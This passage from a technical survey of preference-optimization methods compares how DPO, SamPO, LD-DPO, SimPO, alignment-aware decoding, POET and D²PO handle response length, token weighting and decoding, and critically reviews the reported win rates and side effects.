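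Park and colleagues think longer answers and a biased judge together explain why DPO often seems to stop improving early. In the original DPO experiments, the win rate on HH-RLHF peaked within a few hundred training steps. When Park and colleagues repeated the training with β = 0.1, the answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at the same point. Length and KL divergence kept rising for the rest of the two-pass run, but the win rate didn't.

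With the length penalty, the win rate rose throughout training. The penalized model finished ahead of the ordinary one, even though its answers were little more than half as long and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to produce longer answers, which the judge favors, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. They compared only two runs, but the judge's bias toward length should have worked against the penalized model, which makes its lead more convincing.

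### Scoring equal numbers of tokens

Two later methods change the sum itself. SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains. Only the sampled tokens from the longer response count toward the margin, each with the probability it had in the full response. LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, keeps every token but multiplies the log-probabilities of those beyond the shorter response's length by a factor k between 0 and 1. Setting k to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens.

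In the earlier example, a uniform rise of 0.02 per token added 0.3 to the margin between a 200-token preferred answer and a 50-token rejected one. Under SamPO, the same rise adds nothing because both sums have 50 terms. Under LD-DPO with k = 0.5, the long answer counts as 125 tokens, so the margin rises by 0.15.

The expected SamPO score is the average change per token multiplied by the length of the shorter response, so the method is close to averaging over tokens, as SimPO does. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because averaging removes the variation between tokens. In their test on Tulu 2, a version that used averaging instead had a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, compared with 17.6% for SamPO.

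The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average number of tokens per answer. All the models were trained on UltraFeedback. The first two rows come from Lu and colleagues and the other three from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Length penalty | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-13B | 10.0%, 262 | 15.0%, 372 | 13.4%, 250 | 17.6%, 339 | not tested |
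| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9%, 421 | 23.2%, 422 | 27.4%, 377 | 32.0%, 375 | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3%, 326 | 40.2%, 393 | 41.1%, 318 | 40.8%, 368 | 44.0%, 308 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 8.4%, 167 | 12.6%, 235 | 12.2%, 155 | 14.6%, 200 | 16.8%, 144 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 34.1%, 373 | 35.6%, 437 | 38.9%, 365 | 37.1%, 399 | 40.9%, 356 |

All three corrections shorten the answers relative to DPO. The penalty shortens them more than SamPO in four of the five rows, but its win rate is lower than DPO's in two rows, while SamPO's never is. LD-DPO has the shortest answers and the highest win rates, though Liu and colleagues tried a range of values of k for LD-DPO and report a single setting for the penalty. The best k was 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Ignoring the extra tokens completely gave worse results, presumably because some of the extra text was useful.

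The two groups disagree about how much length correction Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed. Its answers grew by a fifth in one set of experiments and not at all in the other, so DPO does not always make answers longer.

The results are less consistent on the model and datasets that Park and colleagues used. Lu and colleagues found that SamPO shortened Pythia 2.8B's dialogue answers from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened its summaries from 54 to 70, and win rates were higher on both. The length penalty shortened the dialogue answers only to 246 tokens, but that figure may be a copying error, since the table gives another method the same length to two decimal places.

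The largest test used a model based on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. Human annotators judged 78% of its answers acceptable after SamPO and 72% after DPO, but Lu and colleagues don't report how long these answers were.

### Overcorrection and side effects

By 2026, developers of reward models had also tried to remove the preference for length. Reward models also affect DPO, because developers use them to choose and filter preference pairs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 185 words), then with a wordier version of the correct answer (about 477 words). A model with no length bias would choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

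All five reward models were affected by the length of the correct answer. The oldest chose it much more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones chose it less often when it was wordy, so they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. They reduced both biases by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that separates wordy from concise correct answers, and removing it. When the reward models then picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt, the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five.

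Correcting length can also make other behaviour worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Each answer's score was a reward model's rating minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. The table gives averages over four runs at each penalty. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA asks open-ended factual questions.

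| Penalty per 100 tokens | Tokens per answer | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Confidence the model states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model was wrong more often on open-ended questions and stated slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty had neither effect. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, while reward models already score confident answers higher. Fein and colleagues did find that reward models were less accurate when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. But the GRPO experiment didn't test whether this caused the change, and it used one small model and one reward model.

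It isn't clear whether the corrections to DPO have similar side effects. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, including the length penalty and SamPO, and none measured confidence in the text that the corrected models generate. They also proved that scores on a fixed set of responses can be identical whether a correction succeeds, shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the true quality of every response is known. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to generate answers with and without the correction and compare their accuracy, confidence and length.

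## Matching the training score to the decoding rule

DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed since training began, but ordinary decoding uses only the model's current probabilities. Both SimPO and alignment-aware decoding (AAD) try to remove this mismatch. SimPO drops the reference model, a copy of the model from before training, from the training score, while AAD keeps DPO's training and uses the reference model during decoding.

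### SimPO's training score

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token. Writing |w| and |l| for the number of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, the loss for a pair is

margin = (β/|w|) log π(w) − (β/|l|) log π(l)

loss = −log σ(margin − target)

The target is a positive constant that makes training push harder on pairs whose margin is still below it. For one model, Meng and colleagues set β to 2 and the target to 1.6. The margin then reaches the target when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 2.2 times as high in the preferred response as in the rejected one.

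In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues argue that average log-probability is approximately what guides generation, and that DPO therefore optimizes the wrong quantity. This mismatch motivated SimPO, whose reward is β times the average log-probability and so always ranks responses in the same order as that average does.

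The SimPO paper tested the method in four setups. In the Base setups, a base model was fine-tuned on chat data and then trained on UltraFeedback's existing responses. In the Instruct setups, a released chat model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a small reward model picked the best and worst as the preference pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Setup | Before | DPO | DPO with averaging | SimPO | SimPO without averaging | SimPO with a target of 0 |
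|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.0% | 21.5% | 11.9% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 17.1% | 26.8% | 21.7% | 32.1% | 19.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 6.2% | 18.2% | not tested | 22.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 26.0% | 40.3% | not tested | 44.7% | not tested | not tested |

SimPO beat DPO by about four to six points in every setup. It also cut training time by roughly 20% relative to a standard DPO implementation, because it doesn't use a reference model. Without averaging, SimPO's win rate fell below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers.

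SimPO's lead over DPO was smaller on some measures. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO was ahead only on the length-controlled win rate, by 53.7% to 48.2%, because its answers were shorter. On Gemma-2-9B, the largest model they tried, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 72.4% and DPO's was 67.8%.

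### Does average likelihood guide generation?

The claim is roughly true of one decoding rule, beam search with length normalization. Beam search keeps several partial responses at each step. With length normalization, it returns the finished response with the highest average log-probability among those it found. Random sampling and greedy decoding do not compute an average over the response.

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question. It has a 60% chance of writing "No" and stopping, and a 40% chance of writing "Yes" followed by a fixed explanation, each token of which has probability 1 given the tokens before it.

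| | "No" | "Yes" with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, including the end marker | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of the whole response | 60% | 40% |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| Geometric mean of the token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Frequency under sampling at temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Frequency under sampling at temperature 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| Frequency under greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

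The longer answer has the higher average, but sampling produces it less often and greedy decoding never produces it. Normalized beam search with two beams would return it every time. If the longer answer were the preferred one in a training pair, the pair would be correctly ordered under SimPO's score before any training. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a length-normalized likelihood is no longer strictly a probability, and the geometric means here illustrate this because they add up to more than one.

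In their main evaluations, Meng and colleagues sampled the AlpacaEval 2 answers at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.9 and used greedy decoding for Arena-Hard. None of the main evaluations used beam search, so SimPO's gains came under decoding rules that the argument doesn't cover. A direct test would decode the same SimPO and DPO models with and without normalized beam search. If the match between score and decoder caused the gains, SimPO's lead over DPO should be larger with normalized beam search than without it.

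A response's average log-probability can also stay high when one of its tokens is very improbable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured how DPO changed each token's log-probability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10. In a 200-token response, one such fall lowers the average by only 0.05 but makes the response about 22,000 times less likely to be sampled.

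Even when all responses have the same length, SimPO's score doesn't determine what the model writes. SimPO gives the same loss to both policies in the first section's three-response example, as DPO does. Im and colleagues criticize both losses for this reason.

As Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target reward margin, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability, which is supposedly the metric that guides generation. After the win rate peaked, the model kept getting better at ranking responses by this metric while its own answers got worse.

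*MDPO* (2025), which adapts preference training to mathematical reasoning, still repeats the claim that generation approximately maximizes average log-likelihood. *SteadyThought* (2026) uses SimPO for a more defensible reason, that averaging reduces DPO's sensitivity to differences in length.

### Other explanations for SimPO's gains

Averaging may help for reasons unrelated to decoding. DPO with averaging still compares the policy with the reference model, so it keeps most of the mismatch that SimPO was meant to remove, but it reached 21.0% on Mistral-Base, close to SimPO's 21.5%. Meng and colleagues say the pairs in this setup had a strong length bias, which averaging would counteract. *AlphaPO* (2025) notes that the developers of the Tulu models also adopted length normalization.

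This doesn't explain the result on Mistral-Instruct, where the paired responses had similar lengths. Averaging lowered DPO's win rate there from 26.8% to 21.7%, but SimPO reached 32.1%. SimPO may do better because removing the reference model changes which pairs get the most weight. DPO's weight on a pair can fall while the model still ranks the rejected response higher, whereas SimPO gives the most weight to pairs in which the rejected response has the higher average. A weak reference model may also limit training. On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β, which allows more drift from the reference model, could improve the win rate.

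The learning rate matters at least as much as the choice of loss. With the relabelled data, SimPO gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 53.7% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but only 38.8% at 4 × 10⁻⁷. The higher rate also cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 78.5% to 57.4%, while the lower one left it almost unchanged. A gap of five points between two methods could therefore easily depend on how well each was tuned, though this doesn't make Meng and colleagues' comparison unfair, since they tuned the learning rate for every method.

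Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO won 91.6% of comparisons and DPO won 91.2%. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO scored 19.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters less than whether the loss compares two responses, as it does in both SimPO and DPO, or treats each one separately.

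In tests by Im and colleagues, SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct (26.3% vs. 23.7%) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (26.7% vs. 21.7%). On OLMo-7B, however, SimPO reached only 5.2%, barely above the starting model's 4.5%, while DPO reached 9.0%. The decoder works the same way for models trained with either method, so a better match with decoding should have helped on OLMo too. SimPO often works well, but the evidence for the original explanation of why it works is weak.

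### SimPO's objective in online training

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, offer a different theoretical basis for SimPO. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximizes

average reward + α · entropy

where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses. The optimum is

best(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z

This is DPO's optimum with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. Solving for the reward and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels Z, as before, and leaves

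margin = α log π(w) − α log π(l)

The derivation produces SimPO without averaging or a target, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions. Meng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, and the version without averaging scored 11.9% on Mistral-Base. That version uses a response's total log-probability, which determines how often sampling produces the response, so matching sampling more closely gave worse answers.

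Çağatan and Akgün then used the maximum-entropy objective online, training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The reward for each summary was a reward model's score minus β times the summary's average log-probability per token. The log-probability term replaced the usual KL penalty. Dividing by length kept the models from getting a larger entropy bonus by writing longer summaries.

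At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with the KL penalty, all three models soon exploited errors in the reward model, a problem known as overoptimization. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The entropy term doesn't seem to be the reason, because the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with that term set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized with all six entropy settings, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never improved on its starting point.

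Of the two regularizers, the KL penalty pulls a drifting model back because it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The entropy bonus instead raises the reward as the policy's outputs become less probable. If the typical token probability in a summary falls from 50% to 5%, the bonus rises by 2.3β, whether or not the summary is good.

SimPO avoids some of this danger because it trains on fixed responses and usually with a low learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün also think its constant target partly replaces the reference model. In DPO, the reference model's log-ratio sets a different target for each pair, but on Pythia 1B they found that its batch average stayed within a fairly narrow range. SimPO still overoptimized on the same model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, whatever the target, but it did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

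These experiments used one task and one run per setting, so the unexpected result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could be due to chance. They also trained on a reward model's scores rather than applying SimPO's loss to fresh pairs. Still, they show that SimPO's success on fixed data is no evidence that its underlying objective is safe to optimize online.

### Changing the decoder

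Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, keep DPO's training score and change how the model picks tokens. At each step, AAD does the following:

1. Compute every token's probability under the DPO model and under the starting model, given the text so far.
2. Discard any token whose probability under the DPO model is less than a tenth of that model's most likely token.
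3. Among the remaining tokens, pick the one with the highest ratio of DPO probability to starting probability.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the models give the following probabilities for the first token.

| Token | Starting model | DPO model | Ratio | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | yes |
| "No" | 24% | 18% | 0.75 | yes |
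| "It" (as in "It depends") | 15% | 30% | 2 | yes |
| "Banana" | 0.001% | 0.01% | 10 | no |

Greedy decoding picks "Yes", which is still the DPO model's most likely token even though training lowered its probability. AAD picks "It", because training doubled its probability. Without the filter, AAD would pick "Banana". Its probability rose by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but it started so small that the ratio is huge. DPO trains on relatively little data, so ratios for rare tokens are unreliable.

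The filter also helps keep the text grammatical. If the next word has to be "of", both models may give it a probability of about 99%, so the ratio is near 1. A nonsensical token that rose from 0.1% to 0.3% would have a ratio of 3, but the filter removes it because 0.3% is far below a tenth of 99%.

DPO trains an implicit reward equal to β times the sum of the log-ratios over a whole response. AAD maximizes this sum one token at a time, so it may miss the response with the highest total, just as greedy decoding may miss the most likely response. Beam search is more thorough, but when Berdoz and colleagues applied it to the ratio, adding beams quickly made the answers worse unless they used the ratio only where the model was uncertain about the next token.

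### Results and costs

Berdoz and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on six preference datasets, using 10% of the training data. They mostly used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Separate reward models scored the answers. With LoRA, AAD had the highest average score for every combination of model and dataset, ahead of greedy decoding and best-of-2 sampling, which generates two answers and keeps the better one. It also beat emulated fine-tuning, which combines the same ratio with the starting model's probabilities. When they instead trained all the weights of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, AAD came first in eight of the twelve combinations, emulated fine-tuning in three and best-of-2 sampling in one.

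The table shows how often judges preferred AAD's answers to greedy answers from the same DPO model.

| DPO model | Judge | AAD preferred |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 71.5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | GPT-4 Turbo | 75.2% |
| Llama 3B, Skywork data | GPT-4 | 76% |
| Llama 3B, Skywork data | People | 58.7% |
| Qwen 0.6B, Nectar data | GPT-4 | 44% |

The OLMo-2 models provide the most persuasive evidence for AAD because another group had already released them after full training on a large preference dataset. The human evaluation provides weaker evidence. It collected 502 judgments across four baselines, and if each baseline received about a quarter of them, 58.7% is only about two standard errors above an even split.

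The difference between GPT-4 and the human raters may partly reflect answer length. DPO tends to make answers longer, and choosing tokens by what DPO changed could strengthen that tendency. Berdoz and colleagues don't report the lengths of the answers. In one of their examples, greedy decoding labels a thermostat "Smart Home", while AAD gives the same label in a full sentence with an explanation. The longer answer may be more helpful, but a judge that prefers long answers would also reward it for its length.

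AAD needs both models in memory and runs both for every token. On a single GPU it generated text at about half the speed of greedy decoding, and on two GPUs at about three quarters. Best-of-2 sampling takes a similar amount of computation. Developers also need access to the starting model, which they may not have if someone else trained the DPO model.

### Preference information that ordinary decoding leaves unused

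AAD changes no weights, so any improvement must come from information already in the two models. Even at DPO's optimum, a response that training made much more likely can still be less likely than one the starting model strongly favoured. The ratio of the two models' probabilities removes the starting model's preference and leaves only what training added.

Another experiment supports this reading, since contrasting the DPO model with just any weaker model was not enough. Berdoz and colleagues replaced the starting model in the ratio with smaller Llama chat models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter DPO model trained on Skywork data, the average reward fell from 19.3 with the correct starting model to 13.1 and 10.9, below the 13.6 from plain greedy decoding.

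DPO may have worked as intended and still left this information unused, because the KL penalty keeps the policy near the starting model. Decoding by the ratio mostly cancels that restraint. For whole responses, the formula for the optimum shows that multiplying the starting probability by the ratio raised to the power k gives exactly the optimum for a penalty of β/k. AAD resembles the case where k is very large, with the filter as the main remaining safeguard. Training with a smaller β or training more thoroughly might therefore achieve some of AAD's gain.

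The results partly support this. On UltraFeedback, DPO with LoRA raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average reward under greedy decoding only from 0.87 to 0.98, while AAD raised it to 2.22. The training had barely affected the greedy answers, so AAD had a lot left to recover. When Berdoz and colleagues trained all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Skywork data, AAD's win rate over greedy decoding was 61%, down from 72% with LoRA. They suggest that full training puts more of the preference signal into the model's ordinary probabilities.

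AAD was less reliable with PPO. On Skywork data, its answers won only 29% of comparisons with greedy decoding, although it helped on two other datasets. DPO and RLHF share the same ideal optimum, so the formula alone would predict similar results for both. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that PPO doesn't preserve the gap between the two models that AAD relies on.

They also tried to train the unused information into the model. They ran DPO again, with AAD's answers as the preferred responses and ordinary samples from the DPO model as the rejected ones. In the better of two versions, the retrained model's greedy answers beat those of the original model 62% of the time on UltraFeedback and 63% on Argilla, another preference dataset. After a second round, these win rates fell to 50% and 38%.

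## The weight given to the first words of a response

The rest of a response depends on its opening, but DPO's score is a sum over tokens in which the first counts no more than the last. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this equal weighting makes trained models worse at starting their answers. They treat it as one contributor to the "reward-generation gap", their term for any mismatch between a direct alignment algorithm's training objective and the way a model generates text token by token. To address it, they cut the longer response in each preference pair to the length of the shorter one. This nearly doubled the win rate of one DPO-trained model, but it isn't clear that better openings are the reason.

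### Equal counting, unequal consequences

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, and the refusal then runs for another 100 tokens. Training can raise the log-likelihood of the whole refusal by 2 in either of two ways, and DPO's score is the same for both. If training adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each later token, the model still refuses 10% of the time. If it instead adds 2 to the log-probability of the opening alone, the model refuses 74% of the time.

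Xiao and colleagues sampled answers to UltraFeedback prompts and found that models' uncertainty about the next token was also highest in the first positions and fell as the context grew. A poor early choice can spoil the rest of the answer through exposure bias, yet hundreds of later tokens outweigh the early ones in the total.

Training affects tokens unequally even though they count equally in the score. A gradient step raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so a token at 30% is raised 14 times as much as a token at 95%. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured this in real models in *ConfPO* and found that a small set of improbable tokens produced most of the gradient.

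Ordinary DPO also seems to change the opening of a response more than the rest. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three instruction-tuned models with their DPO-trained versions and found that the KL divergence between them was largest in the early tokens. They take this as a sign that early tokens matter most for alignment. The result also suggests that DPO neglects these tokens less than the sum implies.

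### How early the quality gap appears

To find out when a response becomes good or bad, Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and cut both responses at various points. Two fine-tuned models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other on Llama 3 8B, wrote several completions for each opening, and a reward model scored the results. Each opening's prefix quality is the average score of its completions, which measures how good a response with that opening is likely to be.

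The gap in prefix quality between preferred and rejected responses appeared within the first tokens. It grew more and more slowly as the prefixes got longer, and eventually levelled off.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs containing only the first part of each response. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% before training.

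| Share of each response kept | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 25.2% |
| 40% | 24.9% |
| 33% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 21.1% |

Training on only the first half of each response produced the same gain as training on whole responses, but training on only the first quarter produced no gain. This result doesn't show that openings matter more than the rest of a response, because training on only the second half might have worked too.

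In a more direct test, Qi and colleagues let a DPO-trained model write the first tokens of each answer and the reference model write the rest. This gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than blending the two models' probabilities at every token. Much of what DPO had taught the model therefore seems to take effect early in the answer. They see this as a problem as well as a gain in efficiency, since training that mainly changes the opening may raise benchmark scores without improving the rest of the answer.

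### POET and its theorem

Xiao and colleagues call their method Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET). If the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 180, POET keeps the first 180 tokens of each and trains on the shortened pair with DPO, SimPO or a similar loss. It has no settings to tune.

To justify training on an unfinished response, they treat each token as a decision with its own reward. The value of an unfinished response is the further reward that the ideal policy can expect from that point on, minus the cost of moving away from the reference model. For the ideal policy, the implicit reward of any opening is then

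reward so far + value from there on − value at the prompt

Both responses start from the same prompt, so the last term cancels when they are compared. According to the theorem, if labellers compared equally long openings by the reward so far plus the value from there on, DPO trained on those labels would have the same optimum as DPO trained on whole responses. The proof also holds for openings of different lengths, so it is no reason to match the lengths.

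Real datasets record only which finished response was better, and nobody can compute the value term directly. POET leaves the term out and reuses the original label for the shortened pair.

Xiao and colleagues defend this by noting that the quality gap in their experiment levels off. Once further tokens no longer widen the gap, they argue, the difference in value between the two openings must be negligible. That doesn't follow if the reward arrives only when the response is finished, as it does from their reward model, because the whole difference between the openings then lies in their value, however flat the curve has become. But the label stays correct as long as the better response still has the better prospects after the cut, which is a weaker condition than a negligible difference in value.

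They also tested that condition by truncating the longer response in each pair, having a model complete it again, and checking whether the new version kept its rank relative to the other response. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% of UltraFeedback's original pairs. For pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written itself, it stayed the same in 93.8% when a weak reward model had chosen the winners and 98.5% when a stronger one had. The stronger reward model was also the judge in this check, which probably helps explain the 98.5% figure.

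### Gains and losses

The table gives results without and with POET. The first two columns of results are length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge instead of the usual GPT-4, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in earlier sections.

| Starting model | Loss | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | DPO | 12.9% to 24.7% | 10.6% to 17.7% | 11.2% to 14.6% |
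| Mistral-Base (7B) | SimPO | 20.0% to 24.2% | 18.0% to 23.7% | 16.0% to 17.4% |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | DPO | 16.9% to 28.4% | 14.4% to 21.4% | 18.6% to 25.5% |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | SimPO | 28.0% to 33.8% | 25.3% to 32.3% | 13.5% to 14.8% |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | DPO | 65.9% to 70.4% | 63.3% to 58.2% | 36.3% to 29.1% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct (9B) | DPO | 78.4% to 79.7% | 76.1% to 72.2% | 61.2% to 61.7% |

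POET improved both base models on every measure. Results for the instruction-tuned models were mixed, and Llama-3-Instruct lost five points of raw win rate and seven points on Arena-Hard. Xiao and colleagues attribute the falls in raw win rate to shorter answers, which judges tend to mark down. Llama-3-Instruct's AlpacaEval answers did become 19% shorter. Shorter answers might also explain its drop on Arena-Hard, where scores aren't corrected for length, but Gemma's answers became 13% shorter and its Arena-Hard score didn't fall.

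The largest gain was in safety. Xiao and colleagues trained both base models with DPO on pairs in which the safer response was preferred, then gave them 500 harmful instructions. A classifier labeled 45.2% of the Mistral model's responses safe after ordinary DPO and 82.1% after DPO with POET. For Llama, the figures were 78.3% and 87.3%. The argument about openings is most plausible here, because a refusal and a compliant answer usually differ from the first words. But every instruction in the test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

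POET can also make a model worse. In another test with SimPO on Llama 3 8B, POET lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points on the pairs labelled by the weak reward model, where the cut preserved the order in 93.8% of cases. It raised the win rate by 2.0 and 2.9 points on two other sets, where the cut preserved the order in 98.5% and 98.9% of cases. Xiao and colleagues conclude that POET works best when the cut rarely reverses the order.

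That can't be the whole explanation. The order survived least often, at 91.4%, in UltraFeedback's original pairs, and those are the pairs on which POET produced its 11.8-point gain. Xiao and colleagues say the 91.4% figure is less reliable because the model that completed the responses was unlike the models that wrote them. But the three sets in the SimPO test also differed in the size of the quality gap between the two responses, so the test can't isolate the effect of reversed pairs.

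### Prefixes or equal lengths?

POET removes late tokens, which shifts weight to the opening, and makes both responses equally long, which removes much of the length bias described earlier. Xiao and colleagues tried to separate these effects on Mistral-Base. In one version, they kept a fixed share of each response's own length, so the longer one stayed longer. In the other, they first cut both responses to the shorter length and then kept a share of that. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

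| Share kept | DPO, own length | DPO, shorter length | SimPO, own length | SimPO, shorter length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.1% | 23.5% | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 24.9% | 17.0% | 26.1% |
| 75% | 16.2% | 26.7% | 11.9% | 24.5% |
| 100% | 12.9% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 24.2% |

Concentrating training on openings without matching the lengths raised DPO's score by at most 4.3 points and always lowered SimPO's. Matching the lengths raised DPO's score by 11.8 points. Once the lengths matched, DPO did about as well with a quarter of the remaining text as with all of it.

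SamPO offers an even closer comparison with POET. Both methods use every token of the shorter response and the same number of tokens from the longer one, but POET takes the first tokens of the longer response, while SamPO samples them at random from the whole response. On Mistral-Base with DPO, SamPO reached 22.4%, so it achieved about four fifths of POET's gain without emphasizing the opening. The remaining 2.3 points could be noise, since Yoon and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.6 points in the raw win rate for similar models on this benchmark.

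Cutting the longer response to the length of the shorter one predates the argument about openings. It is the extreme setting of LD-DPO, in which the extra tokens get no weight. Liu and colleagues found that giving these tokens partial weight worked better. The best weight for Llama-2-13B-Chat was 0.3, lower than for the newer instruction-tuned models they tested, and they suggest that stronger models can learn more from the extra text.

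The lengths of the training pairs are consistent with this. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, report that preferred responses in UltraFeedback average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. In the pairs labelled by the weak reward model, where POET lowered the win rate, the averages are 357 and 366, so there was little bias towards longer answers for POET to remove.

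SimPO already averages over tokens, and adding SamPO to it made almost no difference (19.6% against 20.0%), while adding POET gained 4.2 points. Averaging doesn't fully correct for length when later tokens are easier to predict. Suppose the first 50 tokens of any response have an average log-probability of −1 and all later ones −0.3. A 100-token response then averages −0.65 and a 400-token response −0.39, whatever their quality. SamPO samples tokens from the whole of the longer response, which leaves this advantage in place. POET removes it by comparing the same positions in both responses. This may explain POET's gain with SimPO, though nobody has tested it directly.

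Xiao and colleagues offer one more piece of evidence for their account. They took five answers to each of 500 prompts from models trained with and without POET and cut the answers off at various lengths. A single fine-tuned model that had not had preference training then completed them all. The openings from the POET-trained models led to better completions at every length. This confirms that POET improves openings, but any method that improved a model's answers would probably improve their openings too.

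### Weighting tokens by position

Shao and colleagues proposed a gentler way to favour early tokens. Their method, D²PO, multiplies the implicit reward of the token at position t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.98, the value that generally worked best, the weight falls to half by position 35 and to 0.018 by position 200.

This also limits the effect of length. The weights add up to 49 for a 200-token response and 50 for a 400-token one, so D²PO gives long responses nearly the same total weight. It therefore has the same ambiguity as POET.

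D²PO also lowers the effective β, because by default it counts positions from the start of the prompt. After a 100-token prompt, the first token of the response has a weight of only 0.13, which is the same as reducing β from 0.1 to 0.013 for that pair. A smaller β helped ordinary DPO in the same experiments. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on their own responses.

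| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 47.6% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 49.9% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| D²PO, counting from the answer | 52.3% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| D²PO, counting from the prompt | 53.5% | 59.7% | 62.1% |

The paper's main comparison uses DPO with β = 0.1, but D²PO's lead is smaller against DPO with β = 0.01, which is better tuned. When the count starts at the answer, so that only the position in the response matters, D²PO beats the better-tuned DPO on two models and loses on the third. On Arena-Hard, default D²PO and the better-tuned DPO score within about two points of each other on all three models.

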